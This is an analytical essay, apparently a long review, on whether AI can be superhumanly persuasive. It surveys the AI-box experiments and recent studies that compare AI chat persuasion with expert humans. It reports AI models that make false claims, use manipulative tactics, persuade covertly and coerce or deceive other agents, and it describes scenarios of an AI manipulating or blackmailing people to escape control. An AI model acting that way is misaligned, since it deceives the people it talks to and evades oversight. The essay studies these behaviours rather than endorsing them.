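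This is a good reason to doubt the strongest sense, because a vigilant listener should be most suspicious when a speaker urges something harmful. It is a weaker reason to doubt the others. Vigilance is useful only if it lets good information through, so a vigilant listener ought to believe a system that is usually right. People also learned which signs to look for by dealing with other people. For example, a careful 600-word reply from a person suggests that they care, because it took effort to write, but an AI can produce one effortlessly. Similarly, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a superintelligent system might find ways to manipulate people that are unlike the ones we are prepared for, just as Go programs found strategies that the best human players had never imagined.

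One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* made an evolutionary argument about speakers instead. Persuading others has helped people to have children for a very long time, whereas mathematics mostly hasn't, so human persuaders may be closer to the limit than human mathematicians. The commenter therefore expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics first, but wasn't very sure, since language models already seemed rather persuasive. But natural selection also acted on listeners throughout that time. The best human persuaders emerged from competition among humans, and they could be far from the limit for a system that didn't evolve through that competition.

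The essay reports a conversation with a friend who thought society would protect itself even if individuals couldn't, because there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Software can be hacked in an instant, the friend argued, but people notice when something strange is going on, and they adapt and push back. The essay replies that a few historical leaders took over their countries anyway. Like the Manifold creator's thermostat argument, the friend's argument is about how much power persuasion can win, not how well a system could do in one conversation. Even an AI that was the best persuader ever might gain little power if its opponents used a copy of it.

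### Practice

Go programs became superhuman by playing millions of games, each of which ended in a clear win or loss. Persuasion is much harder to practise. As one forum post argues, AI systems learn about people mainly by reading what they have written. This may teach a system to predict what people will do without teaching it how to make them do something else. A developer could hire many people for the system to practise on, which would be expensive, or let it practise on other AI systems, which may not react as people do. The post therefore predicts that even very advanced systems will have fairly poor social skills.

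Others replied that companies already have records of huge numbers of chatbot conversations, including some in which the user says something like "you've convinced me". A system without much social skill might also persuade people by knowing more than they do. The results from June 2026 suggest that a shortage of practice hasn't kept AI below the level of skilled humans.

The shortage of training data still matters for superhuman persuasion in its strongest sense. Researchers can ask people their opinion of a tax before and after a conversation, and a developer could train a system on the answers. But nobody can ethically collect thousands of examples of people being talked into ruining themselves. A system that learned only from small changes of opinion would have to generalize a long way to persuade people to do that.

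### Numbers and ownership

McKenna thinks we should worry about the scale and ownership of AI persuasion rather than its quality. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has warned of "hyper-persuasion" by AI. McKenna considers this alarmist, but worries that the few organizations with the resources to build persuasive AI could use it on an enormous scale and come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", McKenna's term for the stock of arguments that a society uses to discuss important questions. This could happen even if all the arguments were honest and the owners believed every one of them.

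McKenna's survey relied on studies of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which found AI about as persuasive as humans. Newer models have made the survey out of date, but the worry about ownership doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated cost as central, comparing a model at the medium level to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Ten million conversations that each have a small effect can decide a close election.

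Whether that would be superhuman persuasion depends on what the comparison holds equal. An AI that has ten million conversations in a week does more in total than any person could. But a campaign with enough money could hire people to do the same, and a comparison that matched resources would give the human side just as many conversations. McKenna's argument suggests that a society could have most of the same problems without superhuman persuasion, but it doesn't show that superhuman persuasion is impossible.

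McKenna also follows a standard definition on which persuasion is intentional, and thinks that AI systems probably don't have intentions. The persuader is then whoever deploys the system. That fits a political campaign, but not the scenario that worries writers on AI risk, in which the system pursues a goal that its deployers didn't want.

### Combining the best persuaders

Believers in superhuman persuasion often argue that most people are susceptible to somebody, so a system that combined the strengths of exceptional persuaders could win over most people. Whether this follows depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose twenty exceptional persuaders can each win over 5% of the population. If they all appeal to different people, a system that combined their strengths could win over everyone. If they all appeal to the same suggestible 5%, the system would still win over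 only 5%. If susceptibility to one persuader is unrelated to susceptibility to another, the system would win over 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Even the higher figures assume that the system knows which approach to use on each person, and that some of the persuaders' success came from something other than their looks, their fame or the crowd around them. Whether someone is susceptible to a particular persuader can also depend on the subject. For example, a man who follows a preacher's religious teaching might not buy a timeshare from him.

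One blogger thinks it is absurd to believe that humans are near the limit of persuasive ability. The blogger argues that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add unlimited time to think, close attention to every signal the listener gives, and rehearsals against simulated people, and that it would never lose its temper. Another blogger compares the sceptics to an ancient Athenian who assumes that nothing can get colder than the coldest day Athens has ever had, when absolute zero is in fact far lower.

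The comparison shows that a record isn't a limit, but not how far away the limit is. In tic-tac-toe, a careful ten-year-old already plays as well as any machine could. A sceptical forum post argues that skill can rise very high only in fields with clear rules and little noise, like mathematics or chess. On this view, persuasion is chaotic, and what we call political genius may just be the right person turning up at the right time. Noise does make any one attempt unreliable, but skill can still show over many attempts, as it does in poker, where good players win money from bad ones even though the game is very noisy.

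### Adults and children

Bengio and colleagues admit that superhuman persuasion is hard to imagine, and compare it to how an intelligent adult can get a child to do things that aren't in the child's best interest. They argue that an AI might have a similar advantage over us because it could know more, reason better, be better at psychological manipulation and be willing to ignore ethical limits.

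Adults influence children a great deal, but they also control their food, money and bedtimes. A fairer analogy for superhuman persuasion would be an adult stranger who can only send a child messages. Such strangers do sometimes succeed, with terrible results, so the analogy has some force even without that control. But many parents, who have both the control and the greater intelligence, can't get a four-year-old to eat a carrot. Being much cleverer than someone helps more with misleading them about the world than with changing what they want.

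The paper's scenarios also go beyond persuasion in the narrow sense. In one, an AI persuades a dictator to help it "in exchange for technological or political advantages", which is a trade. In another, it breaks into computers and finds money or material for blackmail. These may well be the most likely ways for such a system to gain influence, but we can learn little from them about how well it would persuade people by talking.

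Bengio and colleagues point out that some people are hard to persuade, and that an AI that approached one of them would risk exposing its plan. The risk depends on how often people refuse and what they do next. In an invented example, 10% of the people an AI approaches agree to help, and 10% of those who refuse report it. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%. If half of those who refuse report it, the chance falls to 18%. An AI could therefore do a lot of damage without being able to persuade everyone if most people ignored it, but it would need to come much closer to that ability if people were alert and suspicious. The paper suggests that an AI could reduce the risk by earning somebody's trust first. It also notes that in a strict hierarchy, persuading the leader may be enough.

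### Knowing the listener

An AI could have far more information about its listener than a human stranger would. One forum commenter guessed that a system with enough of the data available online about almost everybody might persuade people more effectively than they could persuade themselves. The LessWrong writer who compared text to half a set of chess pieces is more doubtful. Advertisers and religions already tailor their messages to different groups, and the writer suspects that tailoring them to more than about a hundred types of person wouldn't help much. Many people also can't get their spouse to stop smoking, despite decades of knowledge about them, though most haven't studied how large numbers of other smokers quit, as an AI might.

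Patience depends partly on skill and partly on resources. A system that never gets tired or offended will handle a long argument better than most people, and a fair test should count that. A system may also have the time to write to someone every day for a year, as few humans do. Limiting the system and a human persuader to two hours each removes this advantage in time but keeps the advantage in skill.

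The same commenter thought that a persuader could also exploit people's inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman has three job offers. She prefers the interesting job to the well-paid one, the well-paid one to the one near home, and the one near home to the interesting one. Whichever job she picks, she likes another better, so she could keep switching forever. If she has to stop, whoever decides which two jobs she compares last can decide which one she takes. A persuader who wants her to take the job near home only has to make sure that her last comparison is between that job and the interesting one. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, because nobody has paid her, threatened her, lied to her or changed the jobs.

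A system that could spot such circles would have an advantage over human persuaders, who mostly can't. But it could lead her only to options in a circle. If she would turn down a job in a coal mine whatever the alternative, no order of comparisons will get her to take it. Inconsistent preferences therefore support the claim that AI could out-persuade the best humans more than the claim that it could persuade anyone to do anything.

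### A scale with five levels

The same LessWrong writer sets out a scale of persuasive ability, with arguments for and against an AI reaching each level.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as someone in your life who really wants something |
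| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give people entirely new goals |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do this to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of |

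The writer thinks that AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. Even the lowest level is open to doubt, because people know they are talking to a machine. Similarly, early cinema audiences ducked when a train came towards the camera, but audiences didn't start running for the exits as films became more realistic, because they knew they were in a cinema. This argument seems less convincing now that AI systems have out-persuaded expert humans, although experts are not the most persuasive people in history.

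A system at 4a would be no more persuasive in any one conversation than the greatest human persuaders. Its extra power would come from holding so many conversations with the same goal. The writer therefore thinks only scale can take persuasion beyond roughly the best human level, which is close to McKenna's view.

The evidence for level 4b is hypnosis, and it is weak. People generally accept that a hypnotist needs a willing subject and can't make someone hurt themselves or others, and hypnotized people may only be playing along. The writer says it is possible to sell a car to someone who wants one, but "borderline impossible" to sell one to someone who doesn't.

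Level 5 would require a noise or a string of words that made a person's arm move an inch to the left, or made them pick up an axe. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and shining light on the exposed brain. Doing this with speech would be very different, and a seizure is much cruder than walking across a room and picking something up. The writer also points out that brains may be too chaotic to steer or too complicated to simulate, and that conversation reveals little about their inner workings. Similarly, two computers can show identical screens while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other.

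These are good reasons to doubt that level 5 is possible, but level 5 isn't persuasion in the narrow sense. Someone whose arm moves when they hear a noise hasn't changed their mind about where the arm should be. Such control would be closer to grabbing the arm than to giving a speech, so showing that it's impossible wouldn't settle whether a speech could be superhumanly persuasive.

### The AI-box experiments

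Yudkowsky tried to settle part of the argument by playing the AI himself. In his AI-box experiment, two people talk by text. One plays an AI that its makers have isolated from the world, and the other plays the Gatekeeper, who can release it. The Gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI for two hours.

Yudkowsky's published rules for the AI box game forbid the AI player from using real-world incentives, such as offering the Gatekeeper $100 after the game. Within the fiction, the AI may offer "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* adds that the AI can also make threats within the fiction, but that a release doesn't count if the Gatekeeper was tricked into it. The Gatekeeper also has to keep talking for the full two hours, whereas a real guard could leave.

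So the rules separate persuasion from material leverage, at least for the person at the keyboard. The character might gain a cure for cancer by opening the box, but the player gains nothing and may lose a bet. An offer inside the game works only if it changes how the player feels about typing the words that release the AI. The separation is less clear with a real AI, which might be able to deliver the cure, making its promise an incentive, or might be bluffing. The game can't distinguish these cases, because the players agree between themselves how much a promise is worth within the story.

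Yudkowsky won the first two games, and some onlookers couldn't see why anyone would let him out when they could get $10 for refusing. But he wrote the rules only after those games. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, so the ban on real payments didn't formally apply. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, quotes him on three later games with stakes of up to $5,000. He won one and lost two.

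Three wins in five games is weak evidence. Even if the Gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers, and most had probably heard of the game because they were interested in AI risk. The Gatekeeper who lost in the later series wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out. Another player, who goes by Tuxedage, won a game as the AI and then played two more to find out whether he had been lucky. He chose the opponents who offered the most money, and lost both times. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and he was offered $300 to play and $750 if he won.

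Because Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret, nobody else can check whether he stayed within the rules, whether his arguments would work on a less curious person, or whether the Gatekeepers were playing along. Some people suspected collusion. Others replied that someone who had rigged his wins would be unlikely to then lose two games for large sums. That is a fair defence of his honesty, but the losses also make it hard to believe he had extraordinary powers of persuasion.

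If the reports are accurate, the games refute the claim that text alone could never change the mind of someone who had resolved to keep an AI in a box, since one counterexample is enough. They can't show how often this would happen to a guard with a job to lose, or what a superhuman persuader would achieve, since both players were human. The LessWrong writer adds that everyone knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine, and that real prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. One person who let the AI out still recommends keeping dangerous systems in boxes, so what Yudkowsky typed can't have been a general argument against doing so.

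## Experiments in which the AI can only talk

In Yudkowsky's games, a human played the AI. Researchers have since run experiments with real AI systems and many thousands of participants, and in nearly all of them the AI can only chat. It can't pay or punish anyone, or keep any promises it makes. If people change their minds more after talking to it than after chatting about something unrelated, the conversation must have caused the difference.

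Researchers still pay participants in these experiments, so it matters who gets the money and for what. Listeners usually get a flat hourly rate, whatever they end up believing. Researchers may also pay human persuaders for success, which gives the persuaders a reason to try hard but the listeners no reason to agree. In a few experiments, listeners lose money if the persuader succeeds, which makes them harder to persuade. The hourly rate also buys a stranger's attention for a quarter of an hour, which a persuader would otherwise have to get some other way.

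### Debaters, canvassers and online workers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Listeners earned about £12 an hour.

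The researchers sought out skilled human opponents for the AI. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they hired 87 of the best performers from a three-week elimination tournament in which 1,154 workers had competed to change people's minds. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also hired 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose which policies to argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

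| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Top prize | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | £10 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | £1,000 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

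The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, the most persuasive individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, also below the AI's. Among listeners who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

For the coaching study, the researchers invited the debaters back to learn from the AI that had beaten them, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their listeners had moved and what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over them fell from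 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because that estimate pools several experiments.) Board-game players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so eight hours may have been too short.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

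### Is speed a skill?

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote about 280.

The researchers therefore also tested an AI that they slowed to the debaters' pace and told to write messages of similar length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

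Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI normally wins by fitting in more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the different groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, more than their ratings of how well it understood them.

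The tie doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters still made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI. The slowed AI also exchanged more messages with each listener, an average of 6.4 compared with 4.7 for the debaters. So the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim. However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, which may be a poor strategy for anyone limited to 50 words at a time.

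The AI either beat the best debaters or tied with them, depending on whether its speed counts as part of its skill or as a resource, like money, that a fair comparison should equalize. One reason to equalize speed is that typing slows humans down. Someone who spoke at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute phone call would say about 1,000 words. The researchers also didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply, and they stopped participants from pasting text, to keep out messages written by AI, though an experienced campaigner would normally have a file of answers ready to paste.

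But the differences between speed and money seem more important. A long message is still persuasion in the narrow sense, whereas a payment isn't. An experimenter can also give both sides the same budget, but can't enable a debater to write a relevant 294-word reply in under a second without letting the debater use an AI. People usually treat quickness as part of someone's ability. Competitive debaters train to organize evidence quickly, and thinking fast makes someone a better barrister.

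It seems best to count speed as skill, and to count prepared material and the listener's time as resources. By that standard the comparison was not perfectly fair, because the AI could draw on everything it had learned in training, while the debaters had to retype whatever they had prepared. Letting them paste their notes would be fairer than slowing the AI down. A company might still want to slow its AI as a precaution, and the tie suggests this would work.

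### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes an AI more persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual listener or using a larger model seemed to matter less. This supports the LessWrong writer who doubted that an AI would gain much by tailoring its messages very finely, although a few facts about a stranger give an AI much less to work with than years of someone's private conversations would.

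Anna Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported that the extra training made small, freely available models as persuasive as the leading ones. If so, a company that restricts its best model can't prevent others from building a persuasive one.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute took this as a reason to be careful with any training that might affect a model's influence or truthfulness. Similarly, in the 2026 contest with human experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think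 their partner had lied.

Some of the AI's success is therefore closer to deception than to honest persuasion, and the AI would count as less persuasive under a definition that required honesty.

### Giving money and signing petitions

Listeners in these studies could change their rating of a policy without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, asked whether they wanted to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same £1,000 prize.

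Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large, slightly more than the ratio Import AI gave in June. Every penny listeners gave away came out of their own bonus, and the AI had nothing to offer them in return, so the result is hard to explain as a hidden trade.

The stakes were tiny, however. The AI's advantage was less than 15p per person, and someone who gives away 40p may react differently to a request for £400. The canvassers presumably do most of their fundraising in person, so text chat removed some of what makes them effective. When the researchers gave people another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

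*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, that tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing was free but meant giving an organization one's name and email address. The researchers, most of them from the AI Security Institute, paid participants about £12 an hour whether or not they signed, and told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the average amount participants gave from their bonus to the organization behind the petition by 8p.

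The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the strategies worked best for signatures, adding 23.7 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, or to make a series of small commitments, worked nearly as well.

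Changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A man who already wants better treatment for pigs and signs after a seven-minute chat has changed his mind only about whether signing is worth the trouble. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, but a mild form of it. The creator of the Manifold market was worried about an AI getting people to do what they had deliberately decided not to do.

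### Misleading people who are paid to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to that by giving people a financial reason to reject false claims. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest had a chat partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

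People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. When a partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with humans. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with humans. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did, even though each mistake cost the quiz takers money.

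Averaged over both kinds of question, people got about 69% right with Claude as a partner and about 70% with a human partner. Neither group did better than people who worked alone, just as the judge in the economists' example was right no more often after seeing the prosecutor's evidence. A perfectly rational quiz taker can't expect to do worse with a partner than without one, because they can always ignore the partner. The quiz takers who talked to Claude did slightly worse than those who worked alone, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

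They also became warier as the quiz went on. On the first question, people were about 13 points more likely to follow Claude than a human partner, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people saw Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they took its advice less often, but they didn't react this way to human partners. This is the kind of vigilance McKenna described, and it suggests that experiments with a single short conversation may exaggerate how well a dishonest AI would do over a longer period.

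A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant overall difference from the human persuaders, although DeepSeek was better at getting people to choose wrong answers. Both models are now about two years old. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude benefited from sounding certain, since it used more words like "completely" and "totally" than humans did. Sounding certain can't be the general explanation, because the AI in the 2026 contest won while using fewer such words than its human opponents.

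Incentives also failed to protect people in a set of games that Gausen described in a talk. About 16,000 people played, and they had a reason not to share a secret if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets but gave no figures for how far ahead of humans they were. Gausen classified this as deception, a separate category from persuasion.

### Better than which humans?

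"Superhuman" in that talk seems to mean better than the humans who played. These experiments clearly support the weakest of the word's three senses, that AI is more persuasive than a typical person. A lead of 8.2 points over ordinary online workers is large, especially since those workers managed only 4.7 points.

These experiments partly support the claim that AI is more persuasive than the best humans. The AI beat champion debaters, tournament winners and professional fundraisers, all well paid and most well prepared, but the conversations were by text and with strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might anyone the listener already knows and trusts. They estimated that a new persuader drawn from the groups of online workers or debaters would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating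 the AI, but that is weak evidence about the most persuasive person among the world's eight billion.

None of the experiments tested whether AI could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, and the effects fell far short of that. After talking to the AI, 52% of the listeners who had opposed a policy still didn't support it, and people rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these systems are presumably well below the critical level but above medium, since they are more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. It's hard to say whether they have reached the high level, because nobody has measured what a "country-wide change agent" could do in a 14-minute chat.

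### Manipulation on instruction

Google DeepMind's experiments show what conversation adds to one-sided information, and what manipulation adds to conversation. They had no human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is superhuman in any sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of them read cards with slanted information, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics that undermine people's reasoning, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other version the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

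The results depended heavily on the subject. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. But neither had a detectable effect on whether people donated part of their bonus ($3 in the American version of the experiment) to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice. Both versions of the AI moved more people than the cards did, and got more of them to stake the bonus. Staking the bonus was a smaller sacrifice than donating money, because participants thought the investment could double the bonus as well as halve it.

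The AI did worst on health, where people chose between two made-up food supplements. The version instructed to be manipulative got more people to switch supplements than the cards or the other version did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version made people noticeably more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the other version, yet the two were about equally persuasive on policy. How often an AI uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive it is. Results also differed between countries, with India differing most from the others, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

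One of the tactics, the false promise, complicates the idea that these experiments exclude incentives. The researchers ruled out real payments by the AI, but a listener who believes a false promise of payment is still responding to an incentive, just like the target of the bluffed threat about the photographs.

### Waiting for an opening

In all of these studies, the researchers set the topic of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with it, on whatever subjects they liked. For some users, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal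 basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

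Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom found an opening to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage the subject, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never heard it mentioned. But even among those who heard its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Its remarks on the subject typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet there was no sign that the chatbot changed their views any more.

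A large part of what the AI achieves in other experiments therefore depends on access to a listener whom the experimenters have paid to spend time on the subject. The small effect doesn't set a limit on covert persuasion, because Velez and colleagues had told their system to be restrained, and a more skilful one might have found better openings. But pushing harder risks putting users off. Even with so few remarks, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to go on using it.

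### Giving an AI something to threaten with

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, gave an AI leverage, but over other AI systems rather than people. They define persuasion as offering information, arguments or framings that make the target prefer the requested action. Deception gives the target false premises, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties so that the target complies to avoid them. This is close to the economists' distinction between changing information and changing payoffs, except that it treats lies as a separate category.

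In three of the five test settings, one AI agent asked a second to approve something the second had good reason to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the second agent's work or put a named person's finances or reputation at risk. The second agent received an alert whenever the first used one of these tools, which made the threats credible.

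| Instruction | Rise in approvals when the agent followed it (points) | Rise in approvals across all runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Deceive | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Coerce | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Lies worked best by a wide margin. Coercion did poorly across all runs, largely because one model refused to attempt it 95% of the time. The second agent was also good at resisting threats. When it turned down a request after a threat, it usually pointed out the coercion and said it had no bearing on its decision. Perhaps an AI reviewer doesn't have much to lose. A human reviewer with a job and a reputation might be much easier to frighten, so these figures don't show how persuasion and coercion would compare when used on people.

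The labels describe the agents' instructions better than their behavior. The instructions for persuasion forbade making things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim. (The 17.7 in the table excludes those runs, and the 18.9 includes them.) Threats nearly always came with arguments, and the second agent never gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have led the second agent to approve requests, or that they may have given it a respectable excuse for backing down. On Manifold, it was just as hard to tell whether Tony's appeals or the donors' money had changed the creator's mind.

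In another setting, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting. The first agent got the time it wanted in 3% of runs when told to negotiate fairly, 36% when told to persuade, 54% when told to coerce and 70% when told to deceive. But 35% of the persuasion runs and 45% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, compared with 13% of the deception runs. In the persuasion runs, this happened mostly because the first agent turned down a compromise, which left both sides worse off.

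## Evidence from history and from AI in use

In a laboratory, researchers can keep money and threats out of a conversation. Outside the laboratory, many people famous for their influence over others also commanded soldiers or controlled jobs and salaries, so it is hard to tell what their words achieved. Such leverage usually works only while somebody is watching, so how people act when unobserved can help separate its effects from those of words.

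### Who has to keep watching

In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five sources of one person's power over another: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise, and "referent" power, which a person has over people who admire them. Raven added information as a sixth in 1965.

| Source of power | Why the cook washes his hands | Must the owner check? | Does it still depend on the owner? |
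|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | She pays a bonus for it | Yes | Yes |
| Coercion | She will sack him otherwise | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimacy | He thinks she has the right to set the rules | No | Yes |
| Expertise | She has run kitchens for 30 years and must know | No | Yes |
| Referent power | He admires her and wants to work as she does | No | Yes |
| Information | He has seen what grows on a plate after dirty hands touch it | No | No |

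One way to detect leverage is to ask what happens when the influencer leaves and can no longer find out what people do. If the owner goes on holiday, the cook who was afraid of being fired will probably stop washing, while the cook who has seen the plate will carry on, and would do so even if he found out that the owner was a fraud.

This test can go wrong in both directions. Persuasion wears off, as it did for the listeners AI had moved in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts, although nobody had paid them to agree or threatened them. Leverage can also have lasting effects. A cook who washes his hands for a year out of fear may continue out of habit, and an engineer who gives up a password under threat can't take it back. The most informative time to look is therefore when monitoring stops, because compliance that depended on leverage should collapse quickly, while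 people who were persuaded should drift back slowly, if at all.

### Prisoners in China and Korea

During the Korean War, Chinese officers tried to convert captured American soldiers to communism. When some prisoners made propaganda broadcasts or confessed to germ warfare, American newspapers blamed a new technique called brainwashing. Edgar Schein, then an army psychologist, interviewed soldiers as they came home in 1953. He later studied American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons, and published *Coercive Persuasion* with Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker in 1961.

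The captors controlled nearly everything. In the soldiers' camps, they decided who got food, medicine and letters, made the men attend hours of lectures and discussions, removed officers and other natural leaders, and rewarded informers, so that the men stopped trusting one another. In the civilian prisons, interrogators might keep a prisoner in chains and without sleep, and wouldn't tell him which crime to confess. His Chinese cellmates could improve their own prospects by reforming him, so they denounced him for days on end.

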